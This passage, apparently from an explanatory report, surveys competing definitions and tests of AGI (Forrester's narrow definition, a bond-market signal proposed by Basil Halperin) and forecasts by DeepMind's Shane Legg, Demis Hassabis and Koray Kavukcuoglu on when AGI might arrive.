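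Forrester requires competent AGI to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision". This drops most of the breadth and autonomy in the firm's main definition. The Codex of December 2025 came close to meeting this description when it worked on the JavaScript parser. A good specialist program that could never do anything else might come close too.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested looking for signs of AGI in the bond market. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by one percentage point, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by about the same amount. Growth of 10 percent a year would mean real rates of around 10 percent. Rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. This is a useful check on claims of an economic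 transformation, but it measures investors' expectations, and a system could be generally intelligent without making economies grow that fast.

### Forecasts that still put AGI in the future

Two founders of Google DeepMind still spoke of AGI as a future development. One of them, Shane Legg, said on September 16 that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved it. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* adds that he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. Minimal AGI is the lowest of his three levels and is defined by what a typical person can do.

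Demis Hassabis kept moving his AGI forecast closer. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. In an interview published by The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October, he said two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Progress with autonomous agents was part of the reason. In May he had described current agents as essentially a practice run for AGI, so he saw them as a step toward it rather than an example of it. He had said in April that models still couldn't learn continuously, lost track of important details over long tasks, and reasoned inconsistently.

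Hassabis and Legg both mention 2028, but they mean different things by AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes the "Einstein Test" Hassabis proposed for it, which asks whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Einstein did this by 1915, and almost no one else could have. A system that passed would be closer to what Legg calls full AGI than to the minimal kind. If Hassabis is right about the date, a machine with Einstein's abilities could exist at about the time Legg expects one with an ordinary person's abilities.

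Koray Kavukcuoglu had succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August. In an interview published on November 30, he said that AGI remained the laboratory's guiding ambition, though the term had no universally agreed definition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.
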